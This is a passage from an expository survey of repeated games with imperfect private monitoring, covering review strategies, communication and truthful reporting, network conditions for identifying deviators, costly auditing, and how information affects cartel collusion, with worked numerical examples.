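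Sugaya replaces the individual rounds of a block with long reviews, so that players can use very noisy signals. Take the case in the table with an accuracy of 0.6. If a cooperator had to lose enough after every bad result to deter a single defection, the cost of false alarms would be 0.4/(0.6 − 0.4) = 2 per round, all that cooperation is worth. Suppose instead that the reviewer counts the good results and reduces the other player's future payoff only in proportion to any shortfall from a target. The loss per round is then about

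(1/L + 2ε)/(0.6 − 0.4),

where L is the number of reviews in a block and 2ε is the margin by which the target exceeds the expected share of good results. With L = 50 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.2, and it goes to zero as L grows and ε shrinks.

In the earlier example with a public signal, reviews could not reduce this loss because the players could follow the score as it developed. Here the score is private. If the signals are independent, a player learns nothing about her score from her own results, so she has the same reason to cooperate in the last round of a review as in the first.

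When signals are correlated, a player learns something about her score from her own signals. Late in a long review, she may become convinced that her score is already well above the target, and she would then like to defect. Under Sugaya's strategies, she can switch to defection only between reviews. After each review, the reviewer tells her whether her score was high enough for her to stop cooperating. He has no reason to lie, because whenever his message affects what she does, she adjusts his future payoff so that all his actions are equally good for him.

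If player 1 changes her action because of what she thinks player 2 saw, he can learn from her action what she thinks, she can learn from his response what he thinks she thinks, and so on. Sugaya stops this chain of inferences by making the messages slightly unreliable. A player learns much more from a long review than from a message, so if the other player behaves unexpectedly, she concludes that he misread her message and keeps her own view of the review.

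The players send these messages through their actions. To say "yes" or "no", a player repeats one of two agreed actions for a while, and the other player infers the answer from his own results. At the end of the block, players also report what they saw, so that small adjustments to their future payoffs can turn a nearly optimal strategy into an exactly optimal one.

If a block has 50 reviews and each player has two actions and eight signals, a report of 10,000-round reviews would take about 10,600 yes-or-no messages, more than the number of rounds in a review. The number of messages grows only with the logarithm of the review length, so the messages take up a negligible share of the rounds when reviews are long enough. But in Sugaya's construction, even a review of 10,000 rounds requires δ = 0.99999999, which means that the players expect the game to last 100 million rounds.

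The theorem shows that private signals don't rule out cooperation in principle, but few real relationships last long enough for it to apply. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, address this limit by bounding the strength of players' incentives in terms of their patience, the precision of their signals and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium.

### When players are not exactly indifferent

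In the belief-free example, β has to be exactly right. With β = 0.46, a player whose δ is 0.95 instead of 0.9 gains 1 by defecting but loses about 1.06, so she prefers to cooperate even after a bad result. If she never punishes, the other player can safely defect. A player with δ = 0.85 loses only about 0.94, so she always defects. Sekiguchi's starting lottery has the same problem, because its 74% probability is correct only for δ = 0.5.

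The same fragility explains a result of Cavounidis and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals. They study Blackwell equilibria, in which strategies must remain optimal for every sufficiently high δ, and find that constant defection is the only one if every signal can occur whatever the players do.

The proof looks at the first round in which a player randomizes or acts on a private signal. Since the signals are independent, she must be indifferent between the actions she might take. In a Blackwell equilibrium, she must be indifferent for a whole range of discount factors. The difference in payoff between two actions is a power series in δ:

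(difference today) + δ × (difference tomorrow) + δ² × (difference the day after) + …

If a power series in δ equals zero over a whole range of δ, every coefficient is zero. The actions must therefore give the same payoff today, but in the prisoner's dilemma defecting always gives 1 more. So no player ever randomizes or acts on a signal, which rules out punishment, and everyone defects.

This result may not hold in other games if a mixed action makes players indifferent between their actions in the current round. Cavounidis and colleagues give the example of a hawk-dove game, where two doves earn 4 each, a hawk earns 5 against a dove and leaves the dove with 1, and two hawks earn nothing. If both players play hawk half the time, each expects the same payoff that round from either action. They can both play dove in odd rounds and randomize in even rounds, with a player who sees a hawk signal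 in an odd round playing hawk in the next. Averaged over both possible signals, each still plays hawk half the time in even rounds. A player who cheats in an odd round gains 1 but faces a hawk in the next round with probability 17/18 instead of 1/2. These strategies are an equilibrium for every δ of at least 0.8.

Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that independent signals are a special case, and they leave open how important mixed strategies are under private monitoring in general. They also don't rule out ordinary equilibria when the discount factor δ is known. Their result is still a strong objection to cooperation that relies on exact indifference, because people rarely know their own discount factor precisely, let alone each other's.

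Heller raises an evolutionary objection in *Instability of belief-free equilibria*. Suppose that in the example with β = 0.46, a few people in a large population always defect. Against players who follow the equilibrium strategy, they average 2.875, the same as those players earn against each other. When two defectors meet, each earns 1, while a player who follows the equilibrium strategy earns less than 0.4 against a defector. The defectors do slightly better overall, so their numbers grow. Heller shows that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

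### Simpler rules

Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Plausible Cooperation*, doubt that people could find any of these strategies. If a couple take turns cooking and each can either make an effort or not, there are about a billion possible histories after a month. Each person's equilibrium strategy also depends on how often the other gets a bad impression of their effort, and they never observe those impressions.

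Compte and Postlewaite assume instead that a player has only two mental states, normal and upset. She can't control how her signals move her between these states, and she chooses only how to act in each. Because she has few strategies to compare, she might learn by experience which work well. Cooperation then requires that she want to stop cooperating when she is upset, which she will if she loses enough by continuing to cooperate with someone who defects.

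The players also need a way to return to normal at the same time. Suppose that in the example with 90% accurate results, each player becomes upset after a bad result and normal after a good one, and defects when upset. If both are upset, the chance that both get a good result in the same round is only 1%. If only one gets a good result, she cooperates in the next round while the other defects. With probability 81%, he then gets a good result and she gets a bad one, so they swap roles and still don't both cooperate.

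In Compte and Postlewaite's basic model, an occasional public signal solves this problem by letting both players start afresh at the same time. Without such a signal, one player can lead the return to cooperation while the other follows, or both can let good signals repair the relationship more than bad ones damage it. These rules don't always sustain cooperation, and even when they do, an equilibrium without cooperation also exists. Allowing more strategies could support more cooperation in some games, but it would also give players more ways to deviate, so cooperation could be possible in fewer games.

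## What do players gain by reporting their payoffs to each other?

When each player sees only her own signal, she can't be sure whether the others are about to punish her or expect her to punish them. Public announcements solve this problem. If all players announce their latest results after each round, they can use the shared reports to start and end a punishment together, as Green and Porter's firms do by watching the market price. Harrington and Skrzypacz's *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* models a cartel whose members report their sales to each other and then settle up with payments.

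Reported payoffs are useful only if the reports are true, and players often have a reason to lie. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player's result might be good with probability 0.9 if the other player cooperates and 0.1 if he defects. If reporting a bad result leads to mutual defection, a player with a bad result will report a good one, because the punishment would hurt her too. If the other player instead has to compensate her for every bad result she reports, she will always report a bad result.

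### Reports that don't affect the reporter

Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, and Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, remove both temptations by having a player's report change only the other players' continuation payoffs, so she gains nothing by lying. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies the same method to firms that share information about security breaches.

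With three players, this need not waste any payoff. In the earlier example, partner 1 handled deliveries, partner 2 made the product, and customers rated each order in public. Suppose instead that only a third partner, the bookkeeper, hears the complaints. When she reports a late order, partner 1 transfers future payoff worth 2.5 today to partner 2, and when she reports a faulty one, partner 2 transfers the same amount to partner 1. This deters both from shirking, as it did with public ratings, and the bookkeeper's own payoff doesn't depend on what she reports. To deter her from shirking in her own work, the partners use partner 1's reports to transfer payoff between her and partner 2, and partner 2's reports to transfer payoff between her and partner 1.

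Ben-Porath and Kahneman summarize the two conditions behind Kandori and Matsushima's folk theorem. For any two players, the others must be able to pool their information to detect statistically that one of the two has deviated, and to tell which one. Identifying the deviator then doesn't depend on reports from either suspect. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, point out that conditions of this kind require at least three players.

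With only two players, no third player can receive what a suspect loses, so a report that leaves the reporter's payoff unchanged can only destroy some of the other player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with 90% accurate results, each player loses 0.125 per round as a result, as with a noisy public signal.

Compte shows that players can reduce this loss by delaying their reports. Suppose both players keep their results to themselves for a block of T rounds, and a player is penalized only if all T results about him are bad. This happens with probability 0.1^T if he cooperates throughout, and a single defection makes it nine times as likely. The smallest penalty that deters a defection then lowers a cooperating player's expected payoff by 0.125 per block instead of 0.125 per round.

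| Rounds between reports | Penalty, in rounds' worth of the gain from defecting | Average payoff | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.88 | δ ≥ 0.40 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.94 | δ ≥ 0.88 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.96 | δ ≥ 0.985 |

(These figures illustrate the idea and do not come from Compte. The payoffs and penalties ignore discounting within a block.)

A player who can't see their record until the block ends can't tell when it would be safe to defect, as with the private scores in Sugaya's reviews. Compte proves a folk theorem for three or more players, covering payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. Two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

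### Checking one report against another

A player whose payoff doesn't depend on her report is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the players' signals are correlated, they can give her a reason to tell the truth by comparing reports.

Awaya and Krishna show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player loses 1. In each round, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and each player receives a private hint about which one. Suppose a player's hint is right 99% of the time if she cooperates and half of the time if she defects. The two hints then agree 98% of the time if both players cooperate and half of the time otherwise.

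A player's own hint is equally likely to point to either state, whatever the other player does, so without messages nobody can respond to a defection. Both players therefore always defect and earn 0. With messages, they can announce their hints simultaneously, cooperate as long as the announcements match, and defect forever after a mismatch. If a player defects, the announcements mismatch with probability 1/2, whatever he announces. A cooperator who misreports her hint raises the probability of a mismatch from 2% to 98%, so she strictly prefers to tell the truth. With δ = 0.9, each player earns 1.70 on average, or 1.96 if the hints are right 99.9% of the time.

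Players can't work out their payoffs from these hints. Awaya and Krishna chose them for simplicity and note that one can easily change the example so that players do observe their payoffs.

Sugaya's folk theorem needs no messages, so very patient players usually don't need them. Awaya and Krishna ask what messages add when patience is fixed. Let η be the most that one player can change the probabilities of the other players' signals by changing her action. In this prisoner's dilemma, their bound implies that without messages each player cooperates in at most a share 6ηδ²/(1 − δ) of rounds, with later rounds counting for less. For δ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, this is about 5%, so they average at most about 0.1 each. With messages, they can still average close to 2 each if their signals agree closely enough under cooperation.

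Messages don't always help. Suppose the hints agree when both players defect and are unrelated otherwise. A player can then defect and announce the result of a coin toss, which matches the other player's hint as often as an honest report would. Both players defect in every round, with or without messages.

*Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) proves a folk theorem in which players have strict incentives to follow their strategies. A player who randomizes must be indifferent between actions, so strict incentives rule out randomized punishments and limit how harsh punishments can be. The theorem therefore covers only payoffs above what a player can secure against punishers who don't randomize, which is 1 instead of 1/2 in the earlier heads-or-tails example.

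### Seeing one's payoff only some of the time

Reports can also help players who see their own payoffs only some of the time. In Ashkenazi-Golan and Lehrer's model, two such players can reach any strictly efficient payoff if they are patient, even though sending messages lowers their payoffs. They reach it in a sequential equilibrium, which requires them to act in their own interest even after a deviation.

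In the prisoner's dilemma, occasional observation can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose a player sees her exact payoff in one round out of ten. If the other player defects, she earns 0 instead of 3, so he has a 10% chance of being caught each time. If being caught lowers his payoff from 3 to 1 forever, he cooperates if his discount factor δ is at least 0.83, compared with 1/3 if she always sees her payoff.

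She also has to be willing to report what she saw. If the punishment were mutual defection, she would lose 2 per round, so she would keep quiet. If it gave her more than cooperation does, even after the cost of the message, she would accuse him falsely. The players can avoid both problems with a punishment that gives him 1 and gives her 3 plus just enough to cover the cost of the message. This is feasible in the prisoner's dilemma because she can earn as much as 11/3 while he earns 1.

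In *Blackwell's comparison of experiments and discounted repeated games*, Ashkenazi-Golan and Lehrer (2019) characterize all the sequential equilibrium payoffs, including inefficient ones, of two-player discounted games with free messages. Each player sometimes sees her own payoff, never sees the other player's, and knows whether he saw it. They adapt David Blackwell's ranking of information sources. As in Hillas and Liu's definition, adding noise to a better source can reproduce a worse one.

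Suppose the agreed action gives a player a signal of what the other player did, and the signal is right 80% of the time. If she secretly switches to an action whose signal is right 90% of the time, she can deliberately report falsely one time in eight, and her reports will be as accurate as an honest player's. If the new action's signal is right only 70% of the time, false reports cannot raise her accuracy to 80%. The other player knows what he did, so he will eventually notice that her reports are wrong too often. Ranking actions by the accuracy of their signals therefore shows which deviations the reports can detect.

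### Clearing the innocent in a network

With more than two players, an honest player whose payoff falls may not know who deviated. Laclau shows when messages can identify the deviator. In her network games, each player sees only her own payoff, which depends on her own and her neighbours' actions. Everyone can send free messages to everyone else, privately or publicly.

Laclau assumes that a player's payoff changes whenever any single neighbour changes his action, as a firm's profit does in a Cournot market. If the players have agreed on definite actions, a deviator's neighbours all notice at once, but they may not know which of their own neighbours deviated.

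Write N(i) for the set of player i's neighbours. Laclau's theorem states that the following are equivalent:

1. For every payoff function that satisfies her assumption, and for which the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax levels has a non-empty interior, players can sustain every payoff in that set if δ is close enough to 1.
2. For every pair of players i and j, N(i) without j differs from N(j) without i.

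No two players may have the same neighbours, not counting each other. So if a player suspects j or k, somebody else is a neighbour of only one of them, say j. If j deviated, that neighbour noticed it too and can confirm it. If k deviated, she noticed nothing and can clear j.

A witness might lie in her report. Laclau therefore requires deviators to confess in the next round, and the players clear anyone whom at least two people declare innocent. The equilibrium only has to deter one player from deviating at a time, so if a witness lies, the deviator can be assumed to tell the truth.

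Suppose four players are arranged in a line, 1–2–3–4, and each announces a list of innocent players after every round. A player whose payoff was as expected lists herself and her neighbours. A player whose payoff was not as expected lists everyone except her neighbours, and a deviator lists everyone except himself.

| Who makes the list | Nobody deviated | Player 2 deviated | Player 1 deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
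| **Player 1** | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| **Player 2** | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **Player 3** | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| **Player 4** | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

If nobody deviated, every name appears on at least two lists. If player 2 deviated and admits it, his name appears on none, and the others' names appear on at least three. If he lists himself instead, his name still appears on only one.

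Player 1 is harder to judge because his only neighbour, player 2, is the only witness. If she falsely claims that her payoff was wrong, he has only his own vote, and players 3 and 4 can't tell whether he deviated and denied it or she lied. The players therefore punish both. They can do this because nobody is a neighbour of both, so player 2 can punish player 1 while her neighbours, including player 1, punish her.

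Confessing doesn't lower a deviator's payoff, since the others will punish him anyway, and Laclau shows that a small reward after the punishment can make him strictly prefer confessing. Players don't punish a false report that changes nobody's later play.

Messages also help players carry out punishments. Fudenberg and Maskin keep a punisher indifferent between the actions in a mixture, which requires the others to see which actions he took. Laclau has players announce their actions as they choose them, too late for the punished player to exploit the information. A neighbour then checks whether the announcements match her own payoff.

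### Why two players must not share all their neighbours

To prove that the condition is necessary, Laclau constructs a game for any network in which two players, j and k, have the same neighbours. Ignoring some very small terms, their common neighbour i earns 1 if j and k take the same action and 0 otherwise. When i plays C, j earns 0, while k earns 2 from C and 6 from D. When i plays D, the roles of j and k are reversed.

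If j and k always play C and i plays C half of the time, each of the three gets an average payoff of 1. Suppose j instead tosses a coin in every round to choose between C and D, and sends the messages he would send if k were doing so. Player i's payoff then depends on a coin toss, exactly as it would if k were cheating and pretending that j was. No other player can help i tell these cases apart, because every other player is a neighbour of both j and k or of neither.

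Let d be the share of rounds in which i responds by playing D. Player j averages 4d if j is the cheater, and k averages 4(1 − d) if k is. These add up to 4, but the agreement gives them only 2 in total, so at least one of them gains by cheating. The agreement is therefore not jointly rational, although it gives everyone more than the minmax payoff.

A complete network, in which all players are neighbours, fails Laclau's condition for every pair of players i and j, because both have all the remaining players as neighbours. Everyone notices a deviation and suspects all the others. Cooperation is still possible in some games on such a network. In the common project from an earlier section, for instance, the players could punish all suspects at once by stopping their payments. But the folk theorem no longer holds for all payoff functions.

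Adding links can therefore make cooperation harder to sustain. A ring of five players satisfies the condition, but a ring of four does not, because players on opposite corners share both neighbours. A star fails because the outer players all have the same single neighbour. Laclau concludes that when team members can't see each other's effort, each member's pay should depend on the work of some colleagues rather than the whole firm, so that the team can always coordinate.

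### When players see their neighbours' actions

If players see their neighbours' actions, they don't need to work out who deviated, but they still have to convince players who saw nothing. In 1996, Ben-Porath and Kahneman studied this problem with public announcements. They proved a folk theorem for games in which at least two others observe each player, a condition Laclau describes as both necessary and sufficient. With two observers, a true accusation has a second witness to support it, which a player lying alone would lack.

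In Benso's model, players can talk only to their neighbours, so news must pass through people who may distort it. His folk theorem requires the network to be 2-connected, which means that any two players are on a common ring of links. News of a deviation can then travel both ways round the ring, and a single liar can corrupt it in only one direction.

Each message in Benso's protocol carries a random number as an authentication key. If player j spreads a false accusation, a neighbour who knows it is false sends a warning the other way round the ring, together with the key from j's message. A distant player who has heard the accusation from j compares the two keys. If they match, she ignores the accusation, because only j's neighbours could have known the key. If the accusation keeps arriving and no valid warning comes in time, she believes it.

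If the longest ring in the network has n players, the protocol allows up to 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) rounds for the news to reach everyone, which is 28 rounds for a ring of six and 120 for a ring of ten. With the stakes of the prisoner's dilemma, permanent punishment would deter a player who could defect throughout a delay of 120 rounds only if δ ≥ 0.991, instead of δ ≥ 1/3.

The table shows which networks satisfy the condition in each of the three papers.

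| Network | Laclau: own payoffs seen, messages to anyone | Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996): neighbours' actions seen, announcements to everyone | Benso: neighbours' actions seen, messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | Yes | No | No |
| Ring of four | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ring of five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two triangles that share one player | No | Yes | No |
| Complete network of four | No | Yes | Yes |

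The papers in the table differ not only in their signals but also in who may talk to whom and in whose actions affect whom. The two triangles show the effect of communication. Players see the same actions in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model as in Benso's, but in Benso's, players in different triangles can exchange news only through the shared player.

The weaker signal even seems to have an advantage for players in a line of four. Player 1 has only one witness in all three models. In Laclau's model, players can punish him and the witness together because payoffs depend only on neighbours. In the other two papers, payoffs can depend on everyone's actions, so punishing either player 1 or the witness may reward the other.

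These other differences disappear in the complete network, where all players affect each other, can talk to each other, and see everyone's actions if they see their neighbours' actions. The folk theorem holds there if players see actions, but it fails for some games if they see only their own payoffs, even with unlimited communication.

### Paying for an occasional look

Players who normally see only results may be able to pay to find out what someone did, for example by hiring an auditor. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002) prove that if such players are patient and can make public announcements, they can sustain every payoff in the interior of the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs, however much each observation costs. The theorem requires this set to have as many dimensions as there are players.

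The partners from an earlier section divide the game into segments of K rounds. In each segment, each partner secretly picks one round to watch the other and two rounds to do the opposite of what they agreed. At the end of the segment, both announce which rounds they picked and what they saw. If the announcements contradict each other, both shirk forever.

The planned departures give the partners a reason to monitor, as does the money that Ann secretly takes from the till in Rahman's restaurant example. A partner who guesses instead of monitoring is wrong with probability 2/K, and one who shirks in more rounds than she admits is caught with probability at least 1/K.

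Each partner must also be willing to choose her rounds at random, so the payoffs in the next segment exactly compensate her for the cost of looking and of departing from the agreement. Because earlier looks earn more compensation, she is tempted to claim that she looked earlier than she did. If her partner departed from the agreement only once, she could see the departure and then safely claim that she had looked in round 1 and seen nothing unusual. If her partner departs twice, that claim is risky because the other departure might have been in round 1.

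Suppose a look costs 5, five times what a partner earns in a round of cooperation. With segments of K = 200 rounds, looking costs an average of 0.025 per round, and each partner can average 0.9, compared with at most 0.5 if they rely on the output alone. But a partner who skips her look saves 5 and faces only a 1% chance of a contradiction, so the partners must expect the game to last more than 700 rounds. Longer segments would bring each partner's average closer to 1 but require more patience.

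Ben-Porath and Kahneman explain why the partners don't simply look with a small probability in every round. A partner would do that only if she were compensated each time she looked. If she looked in many rounds in a row, she would be owed more than the game's payoffs could provide.

With three or more players, each player has one monitor at a time. If a player and his monitor contradict each other, the others punish both, since they can't tell who lied. They then reassign monitors so that neither of the two monitors the other. Otherwise, the same two players could keep contradicting each other until the others could no longer lower both their payoffs.

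The partners still see their project's output for free, but in this equilibrium they ignore it. They don't use bad results to decide when to look, because patient partners can look so rarely that the cost hardly matters. The scheme works only if this free signal is noisy. If it sometimes proved what the other partner had done, a partner would wait for such a round and report that instead of paying for a look. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) later proved a folk theorem for any cost of observation in which the players never explicitly communicate.

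## Does a more informative signal always support more cooperation?

In most of the examples so far, players who saw more could cooperate more. More generally, Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that when all players see the same signal and use pure strategies, a more informative signal never removes an equilibrium payoff and may add new ones. But extra information can also help a player cheat, tempt players to react too soon, or help someone escape punishment.

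### Why a sharper public signal does no harm

Kandori ranks signals as Blackwell does, with one signal better than another if adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Take the earlier example, in which cooperation pays 2, cheating gains 1, and a bad signal has probability 0.1 if both players cooperate and 0.5 if one cheats. The best payoff is 1.75. Now suppose noise turns one in nine good signals into bad ones. The probability of a bad signal rises to 0.2 if both players cooperate and 0.56 if one cheats, and the best payoff falls to 1.44.

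Players who see the better signal can imitate the worse one. After each good result, a public lottery relabels it as bad with probability 1/9, and the players then act as they would with the worse signal. Each player still knows the true result but can't gain from knowing it, because the others respond only to the relabelled one. Every equilibrium with the worse signal can therefore be reproduced with the better one.

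The argument breaks down when signals are private. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) point out in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that nobody can make a firm act only on a noisy version of what it privately knows. The firm may be able to predict from its private information what the others are about to do, so it has a reason to use that information.

The same problem can arise with a public signal if players also act on their memory of their own actions, as in Kandori and Obara's *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (2006). In the earlier example of two firms, a low price has probability 0.1 if both cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both defect. A rival's defection therefore makes a low price twice as likely if a firm cooperates, but 4.5 times as likely if the firm defects too. The firm can get better evidence by secretly defecting now and then, and it punishes only if the price is low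 in one of those rounds. A sharper public signal might reveal to the rival when the firm defected.

### Results that arrive in batches

Suppose two partners can change their effort every day. Orders arrive at an average rate of 0.5 per week if both work and 0.1 if one shirks. Each partner gets 2 per week when both work, a partner gains 1 per week by shirking, and the punishment is a return to an equilibrium worth 0.

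If the partners learn every evening whether an order came in, their strongest evidence of shirking is a day without one. This has probability 93.1% if both work and 98.6% if one shirks, so it is only 1.06 times as likely after shirking. By the formula for symmetric punishment, false alarms would reduce each partner's payoff by 17 per week, far more than cooperation adds, so the partners cannot sustain cooperation this way however patient they are.

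Now suppose a bookkeeper keeps the orders secret and announces every four weeks whether there were any. The partners punish only if there were none, which happens to honest partners 13.5% of the time. One day of shirking raises this to 14.3%. To deter it, the punishment has to cost each partner about 18, so honest partners lose 0.135 × 18 = 2.4 per batch, or 0.6 per week. Each averages about 1.4. With an announcement every eight weeks, the loss per batch is the same, but the partners spread it over twice as many weeks and average 1.7. (These figures ignore discounting within a batch.)

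Like Compte's delayed reports, batches help because a single threat deters shirking on all 28 days. They also require more patient players. With eight-week batches, the loss from punishment has to be 133 instead of 18.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions, and a shorter delay before players learn the results. These three changes have the same effect when players see each other's actions. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but shorter periods and shorter delays make less cooperation possible if the interest rate is already low.

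The kind of news also matters. Suppose accidents, instead of orders, indicate shirking, and arrive at a rate of 0.1 per week if both partners work and 0.5 if one shirks. An accident is then about five times as likely after shirking, however short the period. Even partners who react to every accident at once can get an average payoff of about 1.75.

Reporting results in batches works only if the partners don't learn them in some other way. If each partner receives her share of the proceeds as soon as an order arrives, she can infer from it what the bookkeeper is trying to hide. Players who see their realised payoffs in every round therefore can't commit to learning them later.

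### Firms that react too quickly

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two firms that sell the same good and see only a noisy market price, as in Green and Porter's cartel. They show that if information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the price depends only on total output, collusion becomes impossible as the time between output decisions shrinks.

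In their numerical example, the price averages 1 minus total output, and the interest rate is 10% a year. The noise in the average price has a standard deviation of 0.03 over a year and about 0.57 over a day. Each firm earns 0.111 a year in the one-round equilibrium and would earn 0.125 if the two split the monopoly profit. The table, calculated from these figures, shows what happens if the firms try to split the monopoly profit and use the harshest conceivable punishment, the loss of all future profit.

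| Output decisions per year | Chance of a false alarm per year | Average yearly profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.118 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.105 |
| 365 | 4.1% | 0.089 |

Firms that decide 100 times a year do worse by attempting full collusion than by not colluding at all. Sannikov and Skrzypacz calculate that even with less ambitious collusion, these firms can earn at most 1.5% more than in the one-round equilibrium. Full collusion would earn them 12.5% more if they could sustain it.

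When a period is a hundredth as long, cheating for one period gains a hundredth as much. But the average price over the period is also noisier, so cheating moves it by only a tenth as many standard deviations. Because this evidence is weaker, the firms can't cut the chance of a false alarm in each period below about a tenth of its earlier level and still deter cheating. There are 100 times as many periods, so false alarms happen about ten times as often.

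The firms could not simply ignore the daily prices and judge the yearly average, because they would see the average taking shape and adjust their output to it, as the agent does in Radner's reviews. Each would also expect the other to cut output to raise the average in a bad year, so both would overproduce from the start.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the result to prices that move gradually. In that version, the firms still can't collude, even though anyone could tell from a chart of past prices whether they were colluding.

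Side payments alone don't help either. Suppose the firms take turns as monopolist while the other produces nothing, and a low price extends the monopolist's turn. This deters the idle firm from producing, but it gives the monopolist a reason to overproduce and drive the price down. The scheme can work if the monopolist is producing at full capacity and the firms can pay each other money.

The lysine cartel, which sold an animal-feed additive, first tried to monitor a target price. When prices fell, the members could only accuse each other. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. With the monthly figures, members received information less often but could tell who had cheated.

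The collapse depends on the order of the changes. If the time between decisions stays fixed and the firms become more patient, they can get close to full collusion by lowering the trigger price. Profit in the example is therefore highest when the firms make decisions at an intermediate frequency.

### Data that helps the cheat

Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator, and each secretly entered its own sales. They saw only the total, so each could work out its own market share but not the others'. Other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only industry totals. Complying with the law doesn't explain why these firms hid their individual sales, since they were already breaking it.

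Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that detailed data can help a firm plan a profitable deviation. They study cartels whose members agree to stay out of each other's home markets. A firm notices immediately if someone sells in its own market, and it can set its own price without data from other markets. Such data would therefore not help it detect cheating or run its business, but the firm could use them to see where cheating would be most profitable.

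In one example, the quantity sold in a market is 4 minus the price when demand is high and 3 minus the price when demand is low. The local firm produces at no cost, while an outsider's cost is 1 per unit. Demand stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9, so the local firm charges 1.95 after a round of high demand and 1.55 after a round of low demand.

A cheating firm that doesn't know which markets have high prices can either charge just under 1.55 and win every market, for an average profit of 1.07 per market, or charge just under 1.95 and win only the half with high prices, for an average of 0.93. If it has seen every firm's sales, it can charge just under the price in each market and earn an average of 1.35. Seeing only the industry total doesn't help it, because high-demand and low-demand markets always balance in this example.

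Under these conditions, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that firms with more precise information must be at least as patient as firms with less precise information to sustain the agreement. If entry into a home market is sometimes hard to detect, more precise information also helps firms catch cheating, and an intermediate level of precision can be best.

Another of their examples compares the two kinds of monitoring in a market where costs and demand never change. Firm 1 can charge a low price, which keeps firm 2 out of its market, or a high price, which is more profitable but attracts firm 2. Firm 1 is so impatient that it accepts a low price only if it can charge a high price in the next round without losing its customers. If firm 2 sees prices, it knows after each low price that a high one is coming, so it enters. Firm 1 therefore never charges the low price, and the agreement fails.

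Now suppose each firm sees only its own price and sales, and a mediator who sees everything tells firm 1 to alternate between high and low prices. Firm 2 doesn't know whether the high prices come in odd or even rounds, so it never thinks a high price is more than 50% likely, and it stays out. Payoff monitoring can therefore sustain an agreement that action monitoring cannot, but only with the mediator's help.

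The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. A more complicated scheme would widen the range, and one firm can be much more patient if the markets differ in size. But Sugaya and Wolitzky also report that full transparency is best for the cartel when demand is linear and firms compete either in quantities or in the prices of differentiated products.

A real bidding ring used secrecy in a similar way. The cartel studied in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) hid the winning bid from its designated losers when it feared that one of them might defect. Suppose a contract costs any firm 80 to carry out, and the lowest bid wins. A loser who knows that the winner will bid 95 can bid just below that and earn almost 15. If the winner instead draws a secret bid at random between 90 and 100, the loser's best deviation is to bid 90, which earns 10.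 The winner still earns 15 on average if everyone keeps the agreement.

### Punishers who share a secret

A player who sees less can also be easier to punish. In Renault and Tomala's example comparing punishments, two players can hold a third to a lower payoff if they randomize jointly rather than independently. Without a mediator, they need a shared secret to randomize jointly, and they can create one only if the third player doesn't see everything they do.

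Olivier Gossner and Tristan Tomala solved a game of this kind in 2007. One punisher chooses T or B, the other chooses L or R, and the punished player chooses W or E. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | T, L | T, R | B, L | B, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays W** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **She plays E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the punishers toss separate coins, each pair of actions has probability 1/4, so she averages −1/4 whatever she does. If they could always choose together between (T, L) and (B, R), she would average −1/2.

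Suppose the punishers see each other's moves, but the punished player sees only those of the second punisher. In odd rounds, the punishers toss separate coins. In even rounds, both follow the coin that the first punisher tossed in the previous round, which she has not seen. Her payoff averages −1/4 in odd rounds and −1/2 in even rounds, or −3/8 overall. The punishers need a new coin for each even round because the second punisher's move in that round reveals the old one to her.

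The punishers can do slightly better by using up old secrets and creating new ones in the same round. Each follows the current secret in about 89% of rounds and randomly does the opposite in the rest. Together, these departures create as much new secret information as the second punisher's visible move reveals. The punished player then averages about −0.40, the lowest long-run payoff the punishers can force on her.

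If the punished player saw both punishers' moves, she would know everything they knew, and they could not hold her payoff below −1/4. No agreement could then give her a payoff of −0.35, because she could do better by ignoring it. If she sees only one punisher's moves, the threat of a −0.40 payoff can keep her to such an agreement.

### Large groups

In a large group, one player's action may barely change what everyone sees. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this with differential privacy, a concept from computer science that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in a database. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, when one player changes their action, the new probability of any event is at most e^ε times the old probability, plus γ.

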